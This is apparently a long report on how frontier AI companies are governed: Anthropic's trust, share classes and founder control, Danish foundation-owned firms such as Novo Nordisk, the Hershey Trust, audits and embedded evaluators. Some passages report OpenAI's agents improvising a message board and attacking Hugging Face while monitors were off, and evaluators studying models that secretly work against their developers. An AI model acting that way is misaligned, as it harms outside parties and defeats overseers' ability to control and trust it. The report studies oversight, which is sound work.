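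The certificate of incorporation requires Anthropic to warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the company's shares. loops assumes the warning is meant to let the trust's directors stop a step that the trustees dislike. These steps are rare, though. To learn whether ordinary safety work is going badly, the trustees would need regular reports or candid conversations with the directors they elected. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has promised to embed in the company could also inform the trustees, if they are allowed to speak to them.

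### The founders' share and the seventh director

Under the plan for the listing, Anthropic has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in the company's profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
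| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors | No |

The main change is the Class F share, which gives Anthropic's founders a majority of votes on general matters however little of the company they own. Weinberg and Pau, who reported the plan for The Information, noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes and own unusually little of the company for technology founders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that issuing more stock won't dilute this majority. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven can outvote all the other shareholders, although they can't vote on the Class T directors.

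Anthropic defends the founders' control by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Their arrangement is safer than Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta in one respect, because a reckless founder would need three others to go along with him. But the seven may not provide much of a check on one another, because they have worked together for years, two of them are siblings, and they lead the company whose conduct is in question.

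HeadTopics describes a further change that directly weakens the trust. The trust will elect three directors on its own and nominate a seventh, who could break a tie. But appointing or removing the seventh director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

| Who chooses the directors? | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
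| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| Common shareholders | 2 | 3, with the founders casting most of the votes |
| Preferred shareholders | 1 | 0 |

This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, but it still makes a considerable difference.

Suppose the trustees conclude that Amodei should be removed because he has shortened safety tests to release a model sooner. Four of the seven directors would have to vote against him. The three elected by the trust alone might do so, and the three elected by the founders' votes probably wouldn't, so the seventh director would decide. If that director supports Amodei, the trustees can't replace them without the committee's consent.

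The rules of Nasdaq, where Anthropic plans to list, would normally prevent the founders from having this influence. They require most companies to have an independent nominating committee, but exempt a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on the committee. That committee can withhold the trust's fourth seat.

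One advantage of a seventh director whom both sides accept is that employees could trust that person's account after he or she had heard the trustees' complaint and the founders' answer. OpenAI's employees did not believe its directors in 2023. The disadvantage is that the trust would no longer be sure of a majority.

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. Under Anthropic's plan, when most of the founders have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. This would slow any attempt to seize the board through shareholder votes and would also make the directors less responsive to ordinary investors.

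### Overriding the trust

The certificate that Anthropic had in October protects the trust well. Stockholders can turn the Class T share into common stock only if the trust agrees and large majorities of several classes approve. loops inferred that any way to get rid of the trust without its consent must be in the unpublished trust agreement, and presumed that a large majority of shareholders could use it.

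Undisclosed conditions of this kind are the main reason to suspect that the trust is powerless. Trustees who know that the shareholders can remove their powers may avoid any decision that would provoke the shareholders. The shareholders might then never overrule them, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the trustees agreed with the shareholders or were holding back.

A second private contract, the "Voting Agreement" mentioned in the certificate, raises a similar doubt. The trust appears to have joined it, and loops notes that it might oblige the trust to elect directors in a certain way. It may be harmless, since startups often use such agreements to record who fills which seat. loops called on Anthropic to publish both contracts and thought the company might do so as part of the listing.

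Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters, presumably exists partly to allow this. The trustees' independence would then depend on how large a majority is required. If nine tenths of the employees had to agree, the founders could use the override only against trustees whom almost everyone in the company distrusted. If half were enough, the override would be closer to a founders' veto.

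Even a high threshold might not protect the trust in a crisis. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 but prevailed because they could leave for Microsoft. At Anthropic, a similar alliance of popular leaders and loyal staff could apparently win a formal vote without anyone having to resign.

The Standard reports that Anthropic's stated reason for planning for the loss of the trust's share is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This argument has merit, because trustees can also become careless or fanatical, and an arrangement that nobody could change would leave the company stuck with them. The objection is that the founders and employees hold the override. They own shares, or have been promised them, and would be judging a dispute about their own work. A court or a regulator could do the same job without that interest.

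If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission ever acquired the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the certificate's public benefit provisions. That is a weak safeguard, because the law gives directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion.

Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked about these arrangements, but it warns investors in its filing that the company's structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests in the short or long term. OpenAI gave its investors a similar warning in 2019.

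### Amazon, Google and other investors

Amazon and Google, which both announced investments of billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023, are the most likely holders of its Class N stock, the class held by strategic partners. Class N holders share in Anthropic's profits but can't vote on directors or mergers, except where Delaware law gives every class a vote, such as on a change that would damage its own rights. (At OpenAI, by contrast, Class N shares give the Foundation control.) If a partner sells its Anthropic shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which carry votes.

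Public investors can't win a vote on general matters on their own, because all the Class A shares together have 49.9 percent of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Investors also lose the board seat that preferred shareholders had. Razavi or someone like her may well remain a director, but would need the founders' support.

A listing makes it easier for investors to sue over the balance of profit and public benefit. In an unlisted company, suing requires a 2 percent stake, which would be worth $30 billion at the valuation of about $1.5 trillion that Anthropic expects. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. The trust presumably can't bring such a suit itself because it owns a single share, so it would have to either replace the directors or persuade an investor to sue.

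However, people can influence a company without holding votes. Weiss distinguishes formal control, such as board seats and vetoes, from informal control over the money, computers or knowledge that a startup needs. Even outsiders with perfect motives and a majority of the board seats may give way to a supplier if the company would otherwise fail.

Anthropic is less exposed to pressure over money than OpenAI was in 2023. By Mowshowitz's account, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. But he estimates that it has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, and he thinks it will need more. Some of that money presumably goes to the cloud businesses of its own shareholders. If the trust wanted to slow development for a year, the trustees would have to consider what Anthropic would owe for computing it wasn't using, and others could press them on this without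 having a vote.

### Appointments since 2023

The trust already had the right to elect one director in December 2023, according to Anthropic. Jay Kreps, a software executive who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026 after about two years, so he must have joined in the first half of 2024. If he was the first director the trust elected, the trustees took at least a few months to use that right.

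The trustees had still not replaced him on 7 October, some five months later. By leaving the seat empty, they gave up their working majority, because the trust's directors held only three of the six filled seats. Under the certificate, the chief executive breaks a tied board vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Amodei and the two directors elected by shareholders could therefore have carried an ordinary decision against all three of the trust's directors.

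The trustees may have had good reasons for leaving the seat vacant. Few people know how to oversee a company of this size, are willing to do it and have no conflicting business, and loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest. The trustees may also have expected no close votes. But the November filing makes the vacancy look worse. Before the listing, the trust could fill the fourth seat alone. If that seat becomes the one that requires the nominating committee's consent, the trustees may have lost that freedom by waiting five months.

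OpenAI's old board also left seats empty, which made Altman's dismissal possible, whereas a vacancy at Anthropic strengthens the chief executive. At both companies, the balance of power shifted because the people entitled to fill the seats did not fill them.

None of these appointments seems to have required a sacrifice from Anthropic, so they are a mild test. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told HeadTopics' source that the real test will come when public benefit is expensive. The trust has people in the right place for that test, since it elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has relevant experience, because a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new medicine. If the two argued for delaying a model or keeping a safety rule, they would do so in a private meeting, and a later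 announcement from management might not mention it.

### Electing directors instead of directing the company

According to Weiss, a structure like Anthropic's must change what the company does about safety without making it lose so much money and talent that the public ends up worse off. He doubts that either OpenAI's old structure or Anthropic's meets both requirements, and he expects most AI startups to find the losses too great to accept.

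Anthropic is now a strong counterexample on cost, since the trust did not stop it from raising $141 billion or from planning what would be one of the largest share listings in history. Other startups might not be able to do this, because investors will accept terms from a leading developer that they would refuse from an unknown one. Weiss's first condition is harder to assess, and Tallarita would probably take the investors' enthusiasm as a bad sign.

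He also thinks companies exaggerate the need for a special legal form. Directors of an ordinary corporation can usually justify safety spending as good for shareholders in the long run, and a startup can ask its investors to promise not to sue. If he is right, Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation adds little protection, and most of what distinguishes the company depends on who elects its board.

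The trust has an advantage over the nonprofit boards Karnofsky described, because its trustees sit outside Anthropic's board and can replace a director who does the job badly. They can judge the directors without judging themselves, and they don't have the divided duties that trouble OpenAI's directors. They also don't have to understand every part of the business, because they can choose directors who do.

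Weiss's concern that directors without a financial stake know less about the technology than the founders applies to the trustees too. Electing directors with relevant experience is a sensible response, but the trustees still have to recognise who is competent and notice when a competent director has become too comfortable with management.

The trustees' distance from management makes oversight harder. OpenAI's former directors learned most of what they knew from the chief executive. Anthropic's trustees are one step further away, because they depend on directors who depend on executives. A director who has failed to ask the right questions is also a poor source for trustees trying to learn about that failure.

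The trustees can't give orders to the directors they elect. Directors must use their own judgement and consider shareholders as well as the public. In normal times this independence is useful, because investors and employees can deal with an ordinary board that meets regularly and knows the business. In an emergency it slows the trustees down. If a dangerous model were due for release within days, they would have to persuade their directors or replace them before then.

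The trust moves the problem of self-selection, which Karnofsky considered a nonprofit board's worst defect, from the directors to the trustees rather than solving it. Trustees serve one-year terms. Short terms normally make officials answer to the people who elect them, who in this case are the other trustees. If a simple majority decides, three trustees who agree with one another could replace the other two within a year. Short terms would then make it easier to remove a dissenter, who might be the only trustee still worried about safety.

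A nonprofit's directors answer to a state attorney general. No charity controls Anthropic, so no state official supervises its mission as the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the OpenAI Foundation's. Instead, the trust agreement reportedly lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. They might sue trustees who pursued a private cause at Anthropic's expense, but they would have much less reason to sue trustees who never challenged the founders.

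## Companies controlled by foundations: Novo Nordisk and others

Nonprofit control of large companies is much older than OpenAI or Anthropic. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer since 1882, and the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the foundation's entire board. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, and that foundation-controlled companies make up 70 percent of the value of the Danish stock market. The German engineering company Bosch and India's Tata group have similar owners.

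An industrial foundation controls an ordinary company. The company's founder typically creates the foundation late in life and gives it the shares instead of selling them or leaving them to heirs. In Denmark, this gift is irrevocable. The foundation's charter usually requires its directors to keep the company going and give any spare profits to charity.

The United States also had many industrial foundations until 1969, when Congress barred private foundations from owning more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares. The OpenAI Foundation avoids that limit because it qualifies as a public charity.

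### The Danish model

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a holding company, Novo Holdings, which holds the controlling shares in Novo Nordisk, the maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy. The Foundation has 77 percent of the votes in Novo Nordisk, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*, but only a little over a quarter of the capital, because its shares carry more votes than those the public can buy. The Foundation, Novo Holdings and Novo Nordisk each have their own board, and Novo Nordisk's employees elect some of the company's directors.

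The directors of a Danish foundation generally choose their own successors, and nobody outside the board can remove them except the state. They also have little money at stake. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, directors received a fixed fee averaging about $13,000 a year, a third of what directors of listed companies earned. Their average age was 64, so few were looking to advance their careers.

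A government authority supervises the foundations, but it checks only whether they obey the law and their charters. It can replace directors for gross violations, but not for running a company badly. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of one recent case, which involved a foundation set up to evade creditors. Private citizens generally can't sue over mismanagement. Foundations must still file audited accounts that disclose any deal in which a director has a conflict of interest.

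### Novo Nordisk's change of board

By autumn 2025, Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, its share price had fallen steeply, and it had replaced its chief executive. The Foundation then decided to replace the board as well.

On 21 October, Novo Nordisk's chairman, Helge Lund, said in the company's announcement (2025) that the board had proposed adding a few directors with new skills and keeping the rest for continuity, but the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". The board and the Foundation couldn't agree, and the Foundation had most of the votes. Lund, his deputy and the five other independent directors therefore said they would not stand for election at a special shareholders' meeting. The four employee-elected directors and Kasim Kutay, who runs Novo Holdings, stayed.

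The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair Novo Nordisk as well. He was the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. One of the Foundation's other candidates, Mikael Dolsten, withdrew before the meeting, and the Foundation decided not to replace him until the next annual meeting.

At the meeting on 14 November, the outgoing directors defended their record by pointing out that the company's market value had doubled, according to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026). Novo Nordisk's record of the meeting (2025) shows that shareholders elected Sørensen and three others. The Foundation could have won even if every other shareholder had voted against it. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, abstained, as the voting adviser ISS had recommended, and CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' pension fund, voted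 against. In a company statement that wallstreet-online reprinted, Sørensen promised to look after all shareholders and talk to the minority.

The critics were right to worry about Sørensen's two jobs. The Foundation is supposed to judge how well the company's board is doing, and its chairman now leads that board. After several foundation-owned savings banks failed in the financial crisis, a 2011 Danish law barred a bank's chairman from also chairing the foundation that controlled it.

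Seven directors left within 24 days, so the Foundation's power to replace them clearly works. But if the Foundation has misjudged the situation, the other shareholders can do little except sell their shares.

### Profits, survival and changes of management

In the studies that Hansmann and Thomsen summarise, Danish foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as family companies and companies with many small shareholders, and their earnings varied less. The usual theory of agency costs predicts instead that foundation-owned companies will perform badly, because nobody with money at stake controls them.

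There are reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Foreign buyers often acquire highly profitable Danish companies that have no foundation to refuse the offer, and those companies then drop out of the comparison. A company that can't easily raise capital may also invest only in its best projects, which raises its average return without raising its total profit. Later research found that large foundation-owned companies did better than comparable companies, while small ones did worse.

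Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned companies with tens of thousands of other Danish companies between 2003 and 2012. They estimated that 30 percent of foundation-owned companies survive for more than 40 years, compared with 10 percent of the others. Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less and lost fewer managers each year than other companies with the same number of managers. The differences from family-owned companies were generally smaller, and foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely than family-owned ones to close or be taken over.

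Low turnover of managers could mean that the owners are patient or that they aren't paying attention, and turnover after a bad year helps to show which. In the year after a loss, managers left foundation-owned companies about as often as they left other companies, and more often than they left family companies. Karnofsky feared that directors whom nobody can remove would keep a failing chief executive. The data don't distinguish dismissals from resignations, but the directors of foundation-owned companies don't seem to do that when the failure shows up in the accounts.

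In a *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and his co-authors disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund the project behind the paper. The funding doesn't make the results wrong, and the team is candid about the paper's limits, but a replication by researchers without such funding would be welcome.

### Managerial distance

Some foundations are legally separate from their companies but have the same directors and no office of their own. Others have different directors, separate offices and several companies to oversee. In an earlier paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen called this difference "managerial distance". They argued that distance, within limits, makes a foundation's directors think like the company's owners instead of its managers.

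Their 2018 paper measures it with a six-part index, under the new name of Foundation Governance Index.

| A foundation scores a point if | Why this might help |
|---|---|
| No more than two of its directors sit on the company's board | Its directors aren't judging their own work |
| Private investors own part of the company | Minority owners can complain |
| The company's shares trade on a stock exchange | The share price shows what outsiders think of the company |
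| It owns more than one company | Its directors can compare them, and could sell one |
| Its address differs from the company's | Its directors are less involved in daily business |
| Its charter has a general charitable purpose | Profits pay for other things its directors care about |

A company cannot have both the second and third features, so the highest possible score is five. Hansmann and Thomsen applied the index to 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. The companies' profit before interest and tax averaged about 5 percent of their assets. Each extra point on the index was associated with an increase of 1.1 percentage points in this figure, after controlling for company size, age, industry and year.

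Board overlap showed a similar pattern. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4 percent, and the rest earned 3.8 percent. Returns were highest where there was some overlap but it made up no more than a quarter of the foundation's board, which usually meant one or two people. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this leaves the foundation independent but well informed. At 39 percent of the companies, the two boards overlapped completely.

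Companies whose foundations kept more distance also changed chief executives more often. Across all the companies studied, about 6.5 percent changed theirs each year, which is low by international standards. Each additional point on the distance index was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of a change, and this link appeared to be stronger when profits were poor. Foundations that keep more distance may therefore get better results partly because they are more willing to replace a weak chief executive.

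About a third of the foundations employed their own full-time chief executive, and the companies those foundations controlled tended to be less profitable. Hansmann and Thomsen think that such a person may come to identify with the company and influence the foundation's board. The finding is weak evidence against the staff that Not for Private Gain proposes for the OpenAI Foundation, because an analyst who checks safety tests has a different job from a chief executive, and profit is the wrong measure of what an analyst would contribute.

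It is harder to show that distance causes the higher profits, because a profitable company can more easily afford a separate office for its foundation or list its shares. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this by calculating the index for 84 of the companies in 1998. The 1998 scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, but profits in 1998 didn't predict high scores later. This is decent evidence that the effect runs at least partly from distance to profit, although one year's profits are a noisy measure. No single part of the index explained the result. The effect also disappeared when they looked only at changes within each company, but the scores barely changed in five years, so that test had little variation to measure.

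### Survivors and selection

Founders don't give failing companies to foundations. A typical founder might transfer a company to a foundation some 30 years after starting it, by which time many weaker companies have closed. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also looked at companies that had already reached the age of 30. By age 60, about 30 percent of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared, compared with 80 percent of the others.

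Even this comparison may make foundation ownership look better than it is. A company that was 45 years old when its founder donated it can't have failed at 35 under foundation ownership. The study also counts a takeover as a failure to survive, and foundations generally refuse to sell. Part of the longer survival therefore comes from that refusal, which isn't necessarily good for the company or anyone else.

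Hansmann and Thomsen reply that foundations had owned the companies in their sample for about four decades on average, long enough for a founder's head start to wear off. This is reasonable, but a foundation that ruined its company in 1975 wouldn't be in the sample. This problem affects the index less, because the index compares surviving foundations with one another.

Denmark's savings banks offer the closest evidence of how foundation control works when a successful founder hasn't chosen it. A 1988 law let co-operative savings associations become listed companies controlled by foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor monitoring. The law had required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well, until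 parliament dropped that requirement in 2011.

Hansmann and Thomsen draw a different lesson from the banks. They argue that directors work harder when they feel like heirs to an admired founder, which the banks lacked. Heavy overlap between the boards and the lack of a founder are both plausible explanations, and 17 banks in a financial crisis are too few to separate them. Either way, foundation control did not stop these banks from taking reckless risks.

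### The Hershey Trust's attempted sale

A foundation can also decide to sell its company. Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, gave the controlling shares in his business to a charitable trust in 1918 to support a school for orphans. By 2002, the trust had 77 percent of the votes in Hershey Foods and 31 percent of the common stock, according to the Southeast Missourian's *State goes to court over possible Hershey Foods sale*. More than half of the trust's money was in the company. That July, the trustees announced that they were looking for a buyer because they had a duty to diversify, Education Week (2002) reported.

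The school's former pupils and the residents of Hershey opposed the sale, as did Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor that autumn. The company employed about 6,200 people in the area. Fisher asked a local court to stop the trustees from agreeing to any sale until it had examined the effects, and Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction 12 days later, on 4 September.

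Two weeks later, President Judge Colins's opinion in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002) upheld the injunction and reprinted Morgan's reasoning. Morgan called the trustees' claim that they were only exploring their options "an affront to the intelligence". He also doubted that they needed to diversify, since they had told the same court three years earlier that the trust had more income than the school could use, and state law didn't require a trust this old to spread its investments. Above all, he held that an attorney general may ask whether a charity's decision harms the public, even if its trustees have the legal power to make it.

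Judge Pellegrini dissented, saying that the trust deed gave the trustees sole authority over investments and that Fisher should have waited until there was an actual agreement to challenge. Otherwise, he argued, an attorney general could take part in the decisions of every charity in Pennsylvania.

In September, the Hershey trustees gave up on selling control of the company, although the chewing-gum maker Wrigley had offered about $12 billion. Judge Morgan then lifted the injunction but ordered the trustees to notify the attorney general promptly if they planned to sell control again, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*.

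It isn't clear that Fisher helped the children the trust exists to support. The Philadelphia Inquirer calculated in *Hershey Co losing money while preserving its trust* (2008) that Hershey's shareholders had earned almost nothing in five years, while shareholders in Nestlé, another would-be buyer, had earned 19 percent a year. Robert Sitkoff of Harvard Law School told Fortune (2016) that the trust was exposing the children's money to "needless risk". Hansmann and Thomsen answer that Hershey has outperformed the market over several decades. Both claims may be right, since the shares could do well over the long run and still leave the school too dependent on one company.

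Pennsylvania's courts let the attorney general question whether selling Hershey was wise, on behalf of workers and neighbours who had no claim on the trust, whereas the Danish authority could have asked only whether a sale was legal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware played a role at OpenAI closer to Pennsylvania's. The Hershey case also suggests that California's 21 days' notice of a change of control is long enough for a prepared attorney general to get an injunction.

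However, this check depends on who holds the office and what voters want. Fisher had the support of residents who marched for their jobs. An attorney general who tried to stop a profitable AI company from weakening its charity's powers might have no similar local support. When the food company Mondelez bid $23 billion for Hershey in 2016, the trust was under investigation and the attorney general faced a controversy of her own (Fortune, 2016). The trust still held 81 percent of the votes, and Hershey's board rejected the offer.

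### What carries over to AI companies

The Danish record is good evidence that directors without shares can supervise a large business. Foundation boards that nobody can vote out have overseen successful international companies for decades. Their experience also suggests that one or two shared directors are enough to keep a foundation informed, whereas at OpenAI nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

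Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can act firmly without losing control of the company. OpenAI's old board dismissed a popular chief executive with no permanent successor ready, whereas the Novo Nordisk Foundation removed directors and had a new chairman who had run the company for 16 years. The foundation was also trying to make the business more successful, so employees and investors had much less reason to resist. It might have met more resistance if it had ordered Novo Nordisk to withdraw a profitable drug.

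One safety advantage of a long-term owner is that it has reason to avoid small risks that add up over time. In the earlier example, skipping six months of tests carried a 1 percent risk of bankrupting the company. A company that took such a risk every year for 40 years would have about a one-in-three chance of going bankrupt, which should alarm a foundation whose main duty is to keep the company in business. But that duty doesn't protect other people from harm that the company would survive.

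Most Danish foundations have an easier job than an AI company's overseers, because the accounts, and sometimes the share price, show whether their company is doing well. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also doesn't have to decide alone whether a medicine is safe, because regulators must approve it before it can be sold. The research on these foundations measures profits, growth, debt, survival and changes of management, but not harm to customers or the public, so it doesn't show whether foundation-owned companies are safer than others.

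Another difference is how the companies are funded. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their growth from their own earnings, but OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on investors.

A typical Danish foundation's charter puts the company's survival first and charity second, so its directors rarely have to choose between the business and the mission. They would probably breach their duty by promising, as OpenAI's charter does, to help a safer competitor.

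## Checks from outside the board: auditors, evaluators and the state

Regulators must approve Novo Nordisk's drugs before the company can sell them, but an AI company in the United States needs no such approval to release a model. Its directors therefore need another source of reliable information about safety, and the public may want someone outside the company to have the power to stop a release.

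### Staff, advisers and internal audit

The simplest addition is a small staff that works for the directors instead of the chief executive. They could read the safety tests, question the engineers and tell the board what the executives had left out. Because the board can end this arrangement at any time, it helps only directors who want to know more.

An internal audit function is a team of employees who check whether the company's controls work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends one for every leading AI developer, drawing on a model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. In that model, the people who build and run a product manage its day-to-day risks, and specialists in risk and compliance set rules for them and question their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups. They are independent of senior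 management and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

Internal auditors would check whether the company ran the tests it had promised and whether anyone acted on the results. They wouldn't normally retest a model themselves. For example, an auditor who found that OpenAI's monitors weren't running on its hacking tests could have told the Safety and Security Committee without a manager's permission, before the attack on Hugging Face.

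Schuett adds that whistleblowers could go to the internal auditors. That might have helped Nathan Labenz, whose complaint about GPT-4 ended up with the staff it was about.

Schuett accepts that internal audit slows a company down and works only if the auditors can recognise bad practices. He also warns that senior managers can capture the auditors. If the chief executive sets their pay and can dismiss them, they have a strong incentive to be lenient. The board can make those decisions instead. At a company like OpenAI, it should probably also bar auditors from holding shares, since an auditor with a few million dollars of stock would lose money by recommending a delay.

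Internal audit of AI safety is still mostly a proposal. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what the auditors should cover, what they should have access to, how often they should report and whether they should be employees. Outsiders are more independent, but using them increases the risk of leaks. The paper suggests that European rules may encourage companies to try internal audit, because it could help them carry out the systemic risk assessments expected under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

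### Yearly audits in Illinois and California

Internal auditors can't help much if the board ignores them. An outside audit that the law requires doesn't depend on the board's interest.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York had already passed laws on transparency and safety, but neither included this requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, covers companies that develop the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

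The auditors will measure each company against its own promises. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone carry out a mass killing or escapes its developer's control. The auditor then checks whether the company follows its framework. Such an audit would presumably have caught OpenAI's missed yearly review of its Preparedness Framework. But a company with a vague framework could pass easily, and a much safer company with a strict one might fail.

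Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026, so the audits will have to work mainly by embarrassing companies or by giving directors and investors evidence they can use.

Critics often object that companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. It also put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor and created a public body to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors, but the auditors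 now have less to gain from pleasing managers, and the public body can penalize them.

California has adopted part of that answer for AI. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. CIO Dive reports that Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Senate Bill 813 sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* reports that the state's Government Operations Agency will write the rules for choosing and regulating these organizations.

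The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill as a voluntary framework, so no developer has to use these organisations. A more ambitious earlier draft would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI models, with one level for legal compliance and a higher one for best practice, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Such standards would have addressed the main weakness of the Illinois law, which lets each company write its own test.

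The two states' laws complement each other fairly well, although neither requires the other. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor, and California determines which auditors count as reputable. Neither law gives the auditor power to stop a release. A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. OpenAI's agents went from their first improvised message board to the attack on Hugging Face in two months.

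### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek a global agreement.

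Embedded evaluators would work inside the company, check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during and after training. They could notice that a monitor is switched off, whereas an auditor who visits once a year may see only the documents the company has prepared. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for other companies. The Guardian's *We must slow the pace* reported Sam Altman's reply that it was a great idea and that "we will do the same".

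Evaluators tried early on to set the terms for working inside AI companies. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said that evaluators should have full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company they assess, and never accept pay that depends on their findings.

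Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals, and the talks covered having company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew decided what to publish. It kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removed only confidential information.

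Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR will publish its risk assessments.

Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is too big to need Anthropic's fees, but it has a partnership to protect, which puts it in roughly Arthur Andersen's position. The arrangement also conflicts with the evaluators' letter. Nonprofits that bring their own money avoid this problem, but they need funding from someone else.

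OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they can talk to |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to |
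| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't "employee-like". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

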